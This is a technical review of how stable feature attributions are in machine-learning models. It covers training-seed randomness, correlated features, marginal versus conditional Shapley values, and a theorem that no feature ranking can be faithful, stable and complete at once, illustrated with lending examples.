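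The drop in drift that Dhayalkar reports is informative, but the uniform finding that attributions become stable at epoch 3 is not, because of how stability is defined. Attributions count as stable from the first epoch at which the average drift over two epochs is no higher than the median for the whole run. Five epochs give four drift values, and if these fall steadily, the median is the average of the middle two, which belong to epochs 3 and 4. The rule then selects epoch 3, however large the drift still is. A fixed threshold based on how much drift users can tolerate would be more useful.

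Sometimes an engineer wants to explain the change itself. *Comparing Explanations is Not Enough, Explain the Change* (2026) subtracts the Integrated Gradients scores before fine-tuning from those afterwards. If the baseline is the same, the result is exactly the attribution of the difference between the two models' outputs. In one example, "headache" had the highest score in the fine-tuned model, but "mild" had gained the most, so explaining the new model alone would have identified the wrong word as the source of the change. "Mild" also gained the most with three different fine-tuning seeds, which is encouraging, though this evidence covers only one word.

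In *Explanation sensitivity to the randomness of large language models* (2024, first published in French in 2023), Bogaert, de Marneffe and colleagues fine-tuned the French language model CamemBERT to separate news from opinion articles. Models trained with different random seeds had similar accuracy but different explanations. For a fair comparison, they kept only models whose accuracy did not differ significantly, and only texts that those models labelled the same way. A logistic regression on linguistic features gave the same explanation every time, because its training has a single solution, but it was less accurate. The largest recent experiment on seeds grew out of this work.

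Loncour, Bogaert and Standaert (March 2026) extended this to 200 fine-tuned models per dataset in *Sensivity of LLMs' Explanations to the Training Randomness*. They used CamemBERT for French and RoBERTa for English, and trained each model for one epoch. The seed determined the order of the training texts, which units were temporarily switched off during training, and the starting weights of the final classification layer. All other starting weights were the same. They applied the same two filters as before and explained the predictions with layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which passes the output score backwards through the network and divides it among the words. LRP involves no random sampling, so it adds no noise to the explanations.

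Their measure of stability compares each model's explanation $e_j$ with the average explanation of all the other models, $\bar e_{-j}$:

$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m} \mathrm{corr}\big(e_j, \bar e_{-j}\big)$$

where $m$ is the number of models. A value of 1 means that all the models agree, and random explanations give about 0. The average is smoother than any single explanation, so these values are higher than the correlation between two individual models. If all the explanations vary equally and are equally correlated with one another, a value of 0.7 corresponds to a correlation of only about 0.5 between any two of them.

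The first experiment tested the effect of context. Loncour and colleagues built a dataset of 10,000 ten-word sentences in which one class contained the name "John" and the other contained "James". They then made a second dataset by shuffling the words within each sentence. Every model reached 100 percent accuracy. With normal word order, the explanations were almost perfectly stable and assigned nearly all the relevance to the name. Shuffling lowered stability only slightly, but the difference was statistically significant for 79 of the 80 texts they checked. The researchers think the models may pick up small, irrelevant relations between words, which then appear in the LRP explanations.

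Stability depended more on the class. In another dataset, the first class still contained "John", but a random word replaced "James" in the second, so a model could recognise the second class only by the absence of "John". Stability in that class was around 0.7, clearly lower than for texts with the name. LRP can only assign credit to words that are present, and here the reason for the prediction was a missing word. LRP spread the credit over other words, with somewhat more at the beginning and end of the sentence and around the replaced word. Some of the agreement between models may therefore come from explanations favouring the same positions, which has little to do with the reason for the prediction.

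A credit notice could have the same problem. If a model rejects an applicant because her file contains no record of a mortgage, a method that can only assign importance to entries in the file has to attribute the rejection to something else, and that attribution may change when the model is retrained. Tabular models usually avoid this by including a column that shows whether the record is missing.

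The task made the largest difference. One task was separating astrophysics abstracts from number theory abstracts, and the other was separating French news articles from opinion pieces. Accuracy was 99.8 percent on the abstracts and about 96 percent on the articles, and the explanations were more stable on the abstracts. Loncour and colleagues suggest this is because the two fields have distinctive vocabularies, whereas recognising an opinion piece depends on subtler relations between words. That would fit the John and James sentences, where a single word determines the answer and the models have little room to differ.

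The evidence for this explanation is weaker than the evidence for the difference itself. The articles averaged 339 tokens and the abstracts 148, and the two sets were in different languages and therefore used different models. LRP may also contribute, because it can give different attributions to two networks that compute the same function. Repeating the experiment with texts of equal length in one language, and with a removal-based method alongside LRP, would help separate these causes.

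## Why correlated features make attributions less stable

When two features carry nearly the same information, a model can rely on either one and make almost the same predictions. For example, a lender might record both an applicant's card balance and their card utilisation, and people with high balances usually have high utilisation. Small changes to the training data or the random seed can then change which of the two the model uses, and the attributions change as a result.

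### The data determine the total but not the split

Linear regression shows the mechanism exactly. Suppose the outcome is

$$y = \beta_1 x_1 + \beta_2 x_2 + \varepsilon$$

where the noise $\varepsilon$ has variance $\sigma^2$, and both features have mean 0, variance 1 and correlation $\rho$. Least squares on $n$ rows gives estimates $b_1$ and $b_2$ with the covariance matrix

$$\frac{\sigma^2}{n(1-\rho^2)}\begin{pmatrix} 1 & -\rho \\ -\rho & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

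The two estimates have a negative covariance, so when one comes out too high, the other usually comes out too low. This helps their sum and hurts their difference:

$$\mathrm{Var}(b_1 + b_2) = \frac{2\sigma^2}{n(1+\rho)}, \qquad \mathrm{Var}(b_1 - b_2) = \frac{2\sigma^2}{n(1-\rho)}$$

With $n = 100$, $\sigma = 1$ and $\rho = 0.99$, the standard deviation is about 0.10 for the sum and 1.41 for the difference. Without correlation, both would be 0.14. To reduce the standard deviation of the difference to 0.14 with the correlation still at 0.99, we would need 10,000 rows.

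The reason is that hardly any applicants differ in the relevant way. We can rewrite the model as

$$\beta_1 x_1 + \beta_2 x_2 = (\beta_1 + \beta_2)\,\frac{x_1 + x_2}{2} + (\beta_1 - \beta_2)\,\frac{x_1 - x_2}{2}$$

Many applicants have high values of both features or low values of both, which is enough to estimate $\beta_1 + \beta_2$. But $x_1 - x_2$ has a variance of only $2(1-\rho) = 0.02$, so almost nobody has a high balance and low utilisation, and the data contain little information about $\beta_1 - \beta_2$.

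Suppose the true coefficients are 1 and 0.5, and we explain the prediction for an applicant with $x_1 = x_2 = 1$. Shapley values with marginal removal are then $b_1$ and $b_2$. Across training samples, the prediction stays close to 1.5, with a standard deviation of 0.10, but the two features are ranked in the wrong order in 36 percent of samples, which makes the flip rate 46 percent. Without correlation, the flip rate would be about 0.04 percent.

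Least squares has only one solution for a given dataset, so a new seed alone would not change it. Many other training procedures can reach different solutions, and correlation makes those solutions nearly as good as the best one. Moving an amount $t$ of weight from one feature to the other raises the mean squared error by $2(1-\rho)t^2$ above its minimum. With $\rho = 0.99$, changing the fitted weights from (1, 0.5) to (0.5, 1) adds only 0.005 to an error of about 1, whereas with independent features it would add 0.5. Near-optimal models, which fit the same data about equally well, form the Rashomon set. When features are correlated, this set can easily contain models that rank them in opposite orders.

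### How different learners split the credit

Training procedures differ in how they divide weight between correlated features when the data don't determine the division. Suppose the covariance with the outcome is 0.80 for $x_1$ and 0.79 for $x_2$ in one training sample, and the reverse in a second sample. With 100 rows and an outcome of variance 1, the gap between the two covariances has a standard error of about 0.014, so such a reversal would be ordinary. The table compares three linear methods at $\rho = 0.99$. Lasso adds a penalty of $\lambda(|b_1| + |b_2|)$ to half the mean squared error, and ridge adds $\lambda(b_1^2 + b_2^2)/2$, with $\lambda = 0.1$ for both.

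| Method | Weights, first sample | Weights, second sample | L2 distance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Least squares | (0.90, −0.10) | (−0.10, 0.90) | 1.41 |
| Lasso | (0.70, 0) | (0, 0.70) | 0.99 |
| Ridge | (0.43, 0.33) | (0.33, 0.43) | 0.13 |

Lasso keeps one feature and drops the other. It gives $x_2$ a positive weight only if $0.79 - \lambda$ exceeds $\rho(0.80 - \lambda)$, and here 0.690 is just below 0.693. Gregorutti, Michel and Saint-Pierre (2013), in *Correlation and variable importance in random forests*, cite earlier work showing that lasso tends to keep one representative of a correlated group at random. Ridge penalises squared weights, so splitting the weight between the features gives a smaller penalty than putting it all on one. The ridge weights differ by $0.01/(1 - \rho + \lambda) \approx 0.09$, while the least-squares weights differ by $0.01/(1-\rho) = 1$.

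Ridge cuts the L2 distance by 91 percent, but the order of the features reverses in all three rows. A lender that reports only the main reason for a refusal would gain nothing from ridge here, while one that shows the scores would give applicants almost the same explanation both times.

Gradient boosting builds a model from many small trees, each of which fits the errors that the earlier trees left. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) argue in *First-Mover Bias in Gradient Boosting Explanations* that the feature a boosted model happens to pick first keeps an advantage over the features correlated with it, and that this advantage grows as trees are added. They simulated datasets of 5,000 rows with 50 features in ten groups of five, then measured the average Spearman correlation between the global SHAP rankings from 50 repetitions. When the features in each group had a correlation of 0.95 instead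 of being independent, this average fell from 0.972 to 0.952 for the best of 30 tuned models, and from 0.955 to 0.927 for a single model with about 15,000 trees.

These drops look small partly because swaps within a group barely change the Spearman correlation. If the ten groups always came in the same order and the five features within each were shuffled at random, the correlation would still be 0.99. Some features must therefore have moved past members of other groups, which can happen when one feature receives the attribution that five should share. The effect was much larger on a real breast-cancer dataset, where 21 pairs among the 30 features have correlations above 0.9. The average correlation between rankings was only 0.376, even though every repetition used the same data.

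The cause of the effect is less certain than the effect itself. The 15,000-tree model was already the least stable of the four main methods when the features were independent, and it also had a higher prediction error (0.77 against 0.61), so overfitting may account for part of its instability. A simplified version of boosting that adds linear terms gives mixed support to the idea that the first feature picked gets most of the credit. Suppose both features start with a covariance of 0.8 with the outcome and $\rho = 0.99$. If the first step fits $x_1$ completely, the covariance of $x_2$ with the remaining error falls to 0.008, and $x_1$ gets nearly all the credit at first. But boosting usually takes smaller steps. With a learning rate of 0.1, the first step lowers the covariance of $x_1$ with the remaining error to 0.7200 and that of $x_2$ to 0.7208, so boosting picks $x_2$ next and the two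 features share the weight. Trees are not linear, and Caraker and colleagues did observe the credit in a group becoming more concentrated as they added trees, but the first pick alone may not be the cause.

Random forests spread attribution more widely across correlated features. They train each tree separately on a random sample of rows, and each split can use only a random subset of the features. When utilisation isn't available at a split, the tree can use the card balance instead. Caraker and colleagues, in their work on the impossibility of perfect feature rankings, expect the shares within a correlated group to even out as a forest gains trees, although their argument for forests is informal.

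Spreading can also give credit to a feature that has no effect of its own. Strobl, Boulesteix and colleagues (2008), in *Conditional variable importance for random forests*, simulated an outcome from twelve features. The first four had correlations of 0.9 with one another and coefficients of 5, 5, 2 and 0. The next four were independent and had coefficients of −5, −5, −2 and 0. When several features were available for the first split, the trees used the fourth feature, with a coefficient of 0, more often than the fifth, with a coefficient of −5. This happens because the fourth feature has a covariance of $0.9 \times (5 + 5 + 2) = 10.8$ with the outcome through its correlated partners, while the fifth feature's is only −5. The first split can't adjust for these partners, because the tree hasn't split on them yet.

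### An older argument about importance

Statisticians were arguing about how to score correlated features before SHAP existed. Much of the argument concerned permutation importance, which shuffles one feature's values across the rows and measures how much the prediction error rises. It is a global score, but it removes a feature the same way marginal removal does.

Strobl's group found that permutation importance overstates correlated features, whereas Gregorutti and colleagues proved that it falls as correlation rises. For two features with correlation $c$ that each have covariance $\tau$ with the outcome, they showed that the importance of each is

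$$2\left(\frac{\tau}{1+c}\right)^2$$

At $\tau = 0.5$, this falls from 0.50 without correlation to 0.14 at $c = 0.9$. An independent feature with a covariance of only 0.4 has an importance of 0.32, so it would rank above both of them.

The two results are compatible because they hold different quantities fixed. The formula fixes each feature's covariance with the outcome, so a higher correlation implies smaller coefficients, whereas the simulation fixes the coefficients and lets the covariances grow. The formula also assumes that the model has learned the true regression function. For a function with coefficient $\alpha$ on a standardised feature, permutation importance is $2\alpha^2$, and the fourth feature in the simulation would score zero. A fitted forest gives it a positive score because some trees use it.

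Whether that extra credit is a mistake depends on the purpose. *The behaviour of random forest permutation-based variable importance measures under predictor correlation* gives the example of genetic studies, where a high score for a marker near the relevant variant may help researchers find it. Dividing credit by Shapley values also goes back to this literature. Kruskal in 1987 and Lipovetsky and Conklin in 2001 used them to divide a linear regression's $R^2$, the share of the outcome's variance it explains, among its features, according to Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020) in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*. They computed $R^2$ for regressions on different subsets of the features, so a feature with a coefficient of zero in the full regression could still get credit.

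### Marginal and conditional removal

The same disagreement carries over to SHAP through the choice of how to fill in a missing feature. Take the model $f = \beta_1 x_1 + \beta_2 x_2$ with standard normal features of correlation $\rho$. Marginal removal ignores the correlation and replaces a missing feature with its average of zero, so the Shapley value of $x_1$ is $\beta_1 x_1$. With conditional removal, knowing $x_1$ changes the expected value of $x_2$ from 0 to $\rho x_1$. The expected outputs when only one feature is known are therefore

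$$v(\{1\}) = (\beta_1 + \rho\beta_2)\,x_1, \qquad v(\{2\}) = (\beta_2 + \rho\beta_1)\,x_2$$

and averaging over the two orders gives

$$\phi_1 = \tfrac12 v(\{1\}) + \tfrac12\big[v(\{1,2\}) - v(\{2\})\big] = \beta_1 x_1 + \tfrac12\rho\,(\beta_2 x_1 - \beta_1 x_2)$$

The score for $x_2$ contains the same extra term with the opposite sign, so the total doesn't change. The term disappears when the features are independent. Chen, Janizek and colleagues worked out the conditional values for linear models with any number of correlated, normally distributed features in *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020).

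As $\rho$ approaches 1, the two features become equal, and each gets half the credit, whichever one the model uses. The table shows the scores for $(x_1, x_2)$ at the input $(1, 1)$.

| Model | Marginal removal | Conditional removal |
| --- | --- | --- |
| $f = x_1$ | (1, 0) | (½, ½) |
| $f = x_2$ | (0, 1) | (½, ½) |

If retraining replaces one of these models with the other, predictions on real data and conditional attributions stay the same, but marginal attributions reverse completely. Lin and colleagues compared a similar pair of logistic regressions, with coefficients of (5, 0, 3, 1) and (0, 5, 3, 1). The advantage of conditional removal shrank as the correlation between the first two features fell and the models' predictions on real data began to differ.

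Conditional removal also helps with the regression on 100 rows at $\rho = 0.99$. For an applicant with $x_1 = 1.1$ and $x_2 = 1.0$, marginal scores are in the wrong order in about 34 percent of training samples, but the order of the conditional scores almost never changes. That order depends mainly on which of the applicant's values is further from average, and only slightly on which coefficient is larger. If the two values are exactly equal, the conditional scores differ by only $(1-\rho)(b_1 - b_2)$, and their order flips as often as before.

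### Giving credit to a feature the model never uses

Conditional removal is stable because it gives $x_2$ half the credit for a model that uses only $x_1$. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, consider this an error. In their example, $x_1$ and $x_2$ are always both 0 or both 1, each half the time, and $f = x_1$. At $x_1 = x_2 = 1$, conditional removal gives each feature ¼, although changing $x_2$ would never change the output. They argue that a program's inputs are the causes of its output, regardless of how the features cause one another in the real world. To find the effect of one cause, we set its value directly and leave the others at their usual distribution, which is what marginal removal does. Conditional removal credits $x_2$ because observing that $x_2$ is 1 tells us that $x_1$ is 1, even though setting the program's second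 input to 1 doesn't change the first.

In *Shapley explainability on the data manifold*, Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues (2020) reply that a model's formula is a poor guide to what the model does. If we can calculate an applicant's sex from the other features, we can rewrite any model that uses sex as one that doesn't, without changing its predictions on real data. Marginal removal would give sex a score of zero in the rewritten model. They took a neural network that predicts income from census data and fine-tuned it to stop depending on sex. It made the same predictions as before for 98.5 percent of people. The global marginal score for sex fell to zero, while the conditional scores stayed similar.

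They also showed that marginal removal can fail even when nobody is trying to hide anything. They generated data with 20 features that are normally all near 0 or all near 1, and in 1 percent of rows they made the first five disagree with the rest. A model learned to detect these outliers perfectly. A correct explanation should give the first five features the five highest scores, but marginal Shapley values failed to do so in a quarter of cases with very little noise and in two thirds with the most noise. Conditional values failed far less often. Marginal removal fails because it mixes features from different rows, which creates new outliers. The test favours conditional removal, since the correct answer depends on a broken correlation and the researchers knew the exact distribution, which is rarely known for real data.

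Chen and colleagues argue that the choice depends on the application, and they tested one application for each option. In the first, they trained a logistic regression to predict defaults on loans from LendingClub, a peer-to-peer lender. They then replaced up to ten of each applicant's features with the average value, starting with the highest score. The predicted risk fell much faster when they chose features by marginal score. This result is almost guaranteed, as they partly acknowledge, because in a linear model the marginal score equals the change in log-odds from setting a feature to its average. The test also assumes that applicants can change one feature without changing those correlated with it, but someone who pays down a card balance, for example, also lowers their utilisation.

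In one experiment, researchers took the activity of 1,000 genes in leukaemia patients and simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of them. A lasso model kept some genes from each correlated group and dropped others. Conditional scores spread credit across correlated genes, so they recovered more of the 40 than marginal scores did. Elastic net, which combines the lasso and ridge penalties, gave a similar benefit. It spreads the weights across correlated genes during training, so marginal scores found more of the relevant genes on the elastic net model than on the lasso model. Fitting the elastic net model took seconds, while preparing the conditional calculation took six hours.

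I think the purpose of the explanation settles most of these cases. A feature that the model never uses can't be a reason in a refusal notice. Suppose a clerical error raises an applicant's recorded balance but not their utilisation. Correcting the balance helps only if the model uses it, and a conditional score can't show whether it does. But a conditional score suits an auditor who wants to know whether a model uses a substitute for sex, because it can give credit to a feature that was left out of the model. Chen and colleagues trained a linear model of mortality without body mass index, and conditional removal still gave the index credit through related features such as waist circumference. They note that a simple correlation analysis could also reveal such substitutes.

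The word "conditional" has another meaning in the older literature. Conditional permutation importance, which Strobl and colleagues proposed, estimates what a feature adds once the correlated features are known, so it lowers the score of a feature that is merely correlated with influential ones. Conditional Shapley values raise that feature's score because they also count the information it provides when the correlated features are unknown. *On the term ‘interaction’ and related phrases* calls it "not outright wrong" to credit such features, though doing so may surprise people used to regression coefficients.

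### Conditional removal and changes to the input

The extra stability under retraining has a possible cost in input robustness. Lin and colleagues assume that the model's output never exceeds $B$ in size and changes by at most $L$ times the distance that the input moves. For Shapley values with a baseline or marginal removal, they prove that

$$\lVert A(f,x,H) - A(f,x',H) \rVert_2 \;\le\; 2\sqrt{d}\; L\, \lVert x - x' \rVert_2$$

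With conditional removal, the constant $L$ becomes $L + 2BM$. A small change in $x_1$ now affects the output directly and also changes the values that the method fills in for the missing features. $M$ limits how fast the distribution of those values can change. For normally distributed features,

$$M = \tfrac12\sqrt{\lambda_{\max}(\Sigma^{-1}) - \lambda_{\min}(\Sigma^{-1})}$$

where $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix and $\lambda_{\max}$ and $\lambda_{\min}$ are the largest and smallest eigenvalues of its inverse. For two standardised features, this is $\frac12\sqrt{2\rho/(1-\rho^2)}$. It equals 0 without correlation, about 0.58 at $\rho = 0.5$ and about 5 at $\rho = 0.99$. If $L$ and $B$ are both 1, the constant rises from 1 to about 11.

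Lin and colleagues moved the inputs of a logistic regression in random directions and plotted the largest change in the attribution against the size of the move. The slope was steeper with conditional removal and grew with the correlation, but it remained finite even when two features were identical ($\rho = 1$), where the bound is infinite. They attribute the gap between the bound and the measured slope to a loose inequality in the proof.

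The loss of stability can be quite small, as in the linear model $f = x_1$, where the conditional scores are $x_1 - \frac12\rho x_2$ and $\frac12\rho x_2$. As $\rho$ goes from 0 to 1, the largest possible change in the attribution per unit of change in the input rises only from 1 to about 1.14. The loss could be larger for data that fall into clusters. In the outlier data, suppose the noise has a standard deviation of 0.15 and we know only one feature of an ordinary row. Moving that feature from 0.45 to 0.55 raises the probability that the missing features are near 1 from about 10 to 90 percent, so a small change in the input replaces nearly all the values the method fills in. Few rows would lie in that range, but people probably want explanations for those that do.

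### Dropping, grouping and decorrelating

A lender can also deal with the correlation before computing any attributions, most simply by dropping one of the two features. In the regression example with true coefficients of 1 and 0.5, a model with $x_1$ alone gets a coefficient of about 1.495 with a standard deviation of 0.10, so its score is stable. The prediction error rises by only $0.5^2(1-\rho^2) \approx 0.005$. However, the score for $x_1$ now includes the effect of $x_2$, and the model can no longer distinguish the few applicants whose balance and utilisation diverge.

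The lender also has to keep dropping the same feature. If it repeats the selection every time it retrains, it will sometimes drop the other one, and the explanations will be as unstable as with lasso. Dropping every feature with a low importance score is riskier still, because correlated features can all look unimportant while their partners are present. *Exploring the variable importance in random forests under correlations* describes this problem for permutation importance. Gregorutti's group therefore recommends removing one feature at a time and recalculating the scores after each removal. With $\tau = 0.5$ and $c = 0.9$, their formula gives each feature an importance of 0.14, but removing one raises the other's importance to 0.50.

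Adding or dropping a duplicate feature can even change the scores of unrelated features, as Kumar and colleagues prove for conditional Shapley values. For example, consider the product $x_1 x_2$ at $(2, 1)$. If the features are independent with mean zero, the expected output is zero until both values are known, so each feature gets a score of 1. If we add $x_3$, an exact copy of $x_2$, then revealing $x_1$ raises the expected output from 0 to 2 unless $x_1$ is revealed first. This happens in two thirds of orders, so the score of $x_1$ rises to 4/3, while $x_2$ and $x_3$ get 1/3 each. The score of $x_1$ is now four times that of $x_2$, although the model's predictions haven't changed.

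Grouping features solves this particular problem. If the Shapley calculation reveals $x_2$ and $x_3$ together as one feature, the group scores 1 and so does $x_1$. Adding their separate scores afterwards gives the pair only 2/3. In the regression example, the score of a group containing both features is $b_1 x_1 + b_2 x_2$, which has a standard deviation of 0.10 for an applicant with $x_1 = x_2 = 1$. For an applicant with $x_1 = 1.15$ and $x_2 = 0.85$, it rises to about 0.23, because the uncertain difference between the coefficients now affects the score. Grouping can't be expected to remove this added uncertainty, because the prediction for that applicant is just as uncertain.

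Lin and colleagues extend their bounds to groups of features by replacing the number of features with the number of groups. In the earlier example with 23 features, using five groups would lower the limit on the change in the attribution from 0.096 to 0.045, but only because there are fewer groups than features. The practical benefit comes from grouping features that can replace each other.

Grouping loses the detail inside each group. An applicant whose notice gives "card debt" as the main reason can't tell from it whether to pay down the balance or ask for a higher limit, which would lower utilisation without reducing the debt. The group boundaries are also a definitional setting. If savings are correlated with both income and age, but income and age are hardly correlated with each other, there is no obvious way to group the three. A lender that finds its groups by clustering each new dataset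 could get different groups each time, so it would do better to fix them in advance.

Decorrelating keeps all the information but changes the features. We can replace $x_1$ and $x_2$ with their average and their difference, which are uncorrelated. The coefficient of the average is $b_1 + b_2$, with a standard deviation of 0.10. The coefficient of the difference is $(b_1 - b_2)/2$, with a standard deviation of 0.71, but the difference is typically about 0.14, so its score also varies by only about 0.10. Marginal and conditional removal give the same Shapley values when features are independent. Chen and colleagues suggest this kind of transformation to resolve the dispute between the two methods, but leave it for future work.

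However, the new features are often hard to explain. An applicant might understand the average of two measures of card debt, but a weighted combination of 20 features wouldn't help them much. Keeping $x_1$ and replacing $x_2$ with the part that $x_1$ doesn't predict is easier to describe, but it gives $x_1$ a coefficient of about 1.495, which includes most of the effect of $x_2$. Starting with $x_2$ instead gives $x_2$ a coefficient of 1.49, so the order of the transformation determines which feature gets the shared credit. Removing correlation also doesn't guarantee independence. A standard normal feature and its square have zero correlation, but the feature determines its square exactly, so marginal removal would still create impossible combinations.

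## Can a feature ranking be faithful, stable and complete at once?

The remedies for correlated features all have drawbacks. Dropping or grouping features loses detail, and conditional removal can give credit to a feature that the model ignores. Caraker and colleagues proved in May 2026 that some loss is unavoidable. If two models put a pair of features in opposite orders, no ranking can be faithful to both models, stable (the same for both), and complete. The proof takes four lines, so the result depends heavily on how "faithful", "stable" and "complete" are defined.

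### The theorem and its proof

Let $I_j(f)$ be the global importance of feature $j$ in model $f$, such as its mean absolute SHAP value, and let $j \succ k$ mean that $j$ ranks above $k$. Caraker and colleagues define three properties of a ranking:

- It is *faithful* to $f$ if $j \succ k$ whenever $I_j(f) > I_k(f)$.
- It is *stable* if it is the same for every model.
- It is *complete* if it puts one feature above the other in every pair.

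The premise is that there are two models, $f$ and $f'$, with

$$I_j(f) > I_k(f) \qquad \text{and} \qquad I_k(f') > I_j(f')$$

They call this the Rashomon property and assume it for every pair of features in a correlated group, although one such pair is enough for the proof.

Suppose a ranking has all three properties. It is complete, so it puts one of the two features first, say $j$. It is stable, so $j$ also comes first for $f'$. But $k$ has the higher score in $f'$, so a ranking faithful to $f'$ must put $k$ first, which is a contradiction. If the ranking puts $k$ first, the same argument applies to $f$.

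The definition of faithfulness is slightly too strong for this purpose. It requires an order for every pair of features with unequal scores, so it conflicts with stability even without completeness. It also rules out ties between such features, which Caraker's group recommends as the solution. A weaker definition, under which a ranking is faithful if it never contradicts the model, fixes both problems. Formally, $j \succ k$ must imply $I_j(f) \ge I_k(f)$. The same proof works, and now dropping any one of the three properties removes the contradiction. A model's own ranking is faithful and complete, alphabetical order is stable and complete, and a ranking that leaves $j$ and $k$ tied can be faithful and stable.

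### What the computer checked

Caraker and colleagues wrote their proofs in Lean 4, a language in which a computer checks every step. The proof of the main theorem assumes nothing about how models behave except the theorem's premise. The computer check therefore guarantees that the conclusion follows from the premise, but not that real models reverse the order of a given pair of features. The quantitative results need further assumptions, which the proofs use as axioms.

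| Result | Main assumptions |
| --- | --- |
| No ranking has all three properties | Two models reverse a pair |
| Boosted trees reverse correlated pairs | Any feature in a group can be the first one picked, and a formula gives the number of splits on each feature |
| One feature's score exceeds another's by a factor of $1/(1-\rho^2)$ | Also, within each model, scores are proportional to the number of splits |
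| Averaging over a balanced set of models gives correlated features equal scores | Also, the constant of proportionality is the same in every model, and groups don't affect one another |

The check exposed two contradictions in the first set of axioms. Under one axiom, every collection of models was balanced, meaning that each feature in a group was picked first equally often. This is false for a collection that consists of one model repeated.

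The paper lists 16 axioms, while the project page by Caraker and colleagues lists six. Most of the difference comes from turning assumptions into definitions. For example, the project now defines the number of splits by the formula instead of assuming it follows the formula. This makes the proof tidier, but whether real boosted trees follow the formula is still an empirical question.

### Any two models that disagree are enough

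Stability usually means that an attribution hardly changes when the model changes slightly. The theorem instead requires the ranking to be identical for all models, however different. Its premise includes no condition on accuracy or correlation. A lender's models from before and after it removes postcodes satisfy the premise, but nobody would expect one ranking to suit both. In an appendix comparing their result with Arrow's theorem on voting, Caraker and colleagues concede that requiring a constant ranking makes it "trivially impossible" to agree with conflicting models.

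The theorem is more interesting when the two models are equally good. Suppose two features are interchangeable, meaning that swapping their columns leaves the joint distribution of the features and the outcome unchanged. For any model $f$, define $f'(x_1, x_2) = f(x_2, x_1)$. Then $f'$ has the same expected loss as $f$, but with the two features' importance scores swapped. If those scores differ, $f$ and $f'$ satisfy the theorem's premise.

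This argument also applies to uncorrelated features. Two independent features with equal effects are interchangeable, so a linear model that gives them weights of 1.01 and 0.99 is exactly as good as one with the weights swapped. Caraker's group lists zero correlation as an exception to the theorem, which doesn't seem right for such features.

Correlation matters because it lets equally good models differ by more. In the linear model with two standardised features, consider all weights whose mean squared error is at most $e$ above the minimum. Within this set, the difference $b_1 - b_2$ can move away from its best-fitting value by up to

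$$\sqrt{\frac{2e}{1-\rho}}$$

For $e = 0.005$, this is 0.1 without correlation and 1 at $\rho = 0.99$. If both best-fitting weights are 1, the near-optimal models without correlation include (1.05, 0.95) and its mirror image, which few people would call a disagreement. At $\rho = 0.99$ they include (1.5, 0.5) and (0.5, 1.5). We could relax faithfulness further by letting a ranking contradict a model when the two weights differ by at most some tolerance. A tolerance of 0.1 would then allow one fixed ranking for all the near-optimal models without correlation, but at $\rho = 0.99$ the tolerance would have to be 1, as large as the best-fitting weights.

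The premise also requires something to vary between training runs. When Caraker and colleagues trained boosted trees without sampling rows or columns, all 50 seeds gave identical rankings. The reversals returned when each model was trained on a different 80 percent of the rows. This produced 45 unstable pairs, compared with 67 when the data were fixed and the software sampled rows itself. A lender with a deterministic training procedure may therefore see no reversals until its data change.

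### When features are only roughly interchangeable

If two features are exactly interchangeable and the training procedure treats them alike, each ranks higher than the other in half of the models, ignoring ties. Any fixed order of the two is therefore wrong for half of the models. Real features are rarely exactly interchangeable, so a version of the theorem that allows for degrees of interchangeability is more useful.

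Suppose feature $j$ ranks above feature $k$ in a share $p$ of models. A fixed ranking that puts $j$ above $k$ is wrong for a share $1-p$ of the models, and the reverse order is wrong for a share $p$, so the best fixed order is wrong for a share $\min(p, 1-p)$. The flip rate, which is the probability that two randomly chosen models order the features differently, is $2p(1-p)$.

| Share $p$ with $j$ above $k$ | Models for which the best fixed order is wrong | Pairs of models that disagree (flip rate) |
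| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 50% | 50% |
| 0.6 | 40% | 48% |
| 0.75 | 25% | 37.5% |
| 0.9 | 10% | 18% |
| 0.99 | 1% | 2% |

A lender that wants to predict how its next model will rank two features should use the order that most models give, rather than the order in its current model. The majority order is wrong no more often than two models disagree. When 90 percent of models give the same order ($p = 0.9$), using it cuts the error from 18 to 10 percent.

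Caraker and colleagues also claim that there are exactly two families of methods: complete rankings that contradict half of the models on interchangeable features, and averages that report ties. This describes the case $p = 0.5$. At $p = 0.9$, a fixed and complete ranking is right for nine models in ten, and many users would probably prefer it to a tie.

$p$ depends on the size of one feature's lead relative to how much that lead varies across models. If the lead is normally distributed with mean $\Delta$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, then $p = \Phi(\Delta/\sigma)$. In the breast-cancer data, "worst perimeter" and "worst area" both describe the largest cell nuclei in a sample and have a correlation of 0.98. One leads the other by an average of about 0.15 standard deviations, which gives $p = 0.56$ and a flip rate of 49 percent, compared with the 48 percent reported for 50 boosted-tree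 models. The mean area and the mean number of concave points are also highly correlated, at 0.82, but their importance differs much more, and their flip rate was only 2 percent.

In a larger test with 1,325 correlated feature pairs from six datasets, the bell-curve formula also closely matched the minority share (the share of models with the less common order) when $\Delta/\sigma$ was at least 0.5. Below 0.5, it predicted an average minority share of 40 percent, but the actual figure was 18 percent. This may be because some models ignore both features, producing a tie at zero that counts for neither order.

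### How often real rankings reverse

Caraker and colleagues trained 20 boosted-tree models, differing only in their seed, on each of 77 public datasets, mostly from a standard benchmark collection. They then checked every pair of features with an absolute correlation above 0.5. Such pairs existed in 71 datasets, and 52 of the 77 (68 percent) had at least one unstable pair.

The paper uses "flip rate" for both the share of model pairs that disagree and the share of models in the minority. The survey uses the second meaning, with a threshold of 10 percent, which is fairly demanding for a single pair of features. With 20 models, at least three must be in the minority to exceed the threshold, so at least 27 percent of model pairs disagree.

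The standard for a whole dataset is much weaker, because a single unstable pair is enough for it to count as unstable. Caraker's group calls its figure of 68 percent of datasets a conservative estimate, since a test with 20 models misses about two thirds of pairs whose true minority share is exactly 10 percent. But a pair with a true minority share of only 5 percent also has a 7.5 percent chance of exceeding the threshold in such a test. A dataset with 30 such pairs that varied independently would count as unstable 90 percent of the time. This may partly explain why 35 percent of datasets with fewer than 20 features count as unstable, compared with 93 percent of larger ones.

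The paper's introduction says that a different feature becomes the most important in 68 percent of the datasets, but the survey doesn't show this. The unstable pair can be anywhere in the ranking, including near the bottom, where few people would notice. In Lin and Wang's credit models, the changes were mostly in the middle. A survey that counted only pairs among the top five features would be more relevant to most users.

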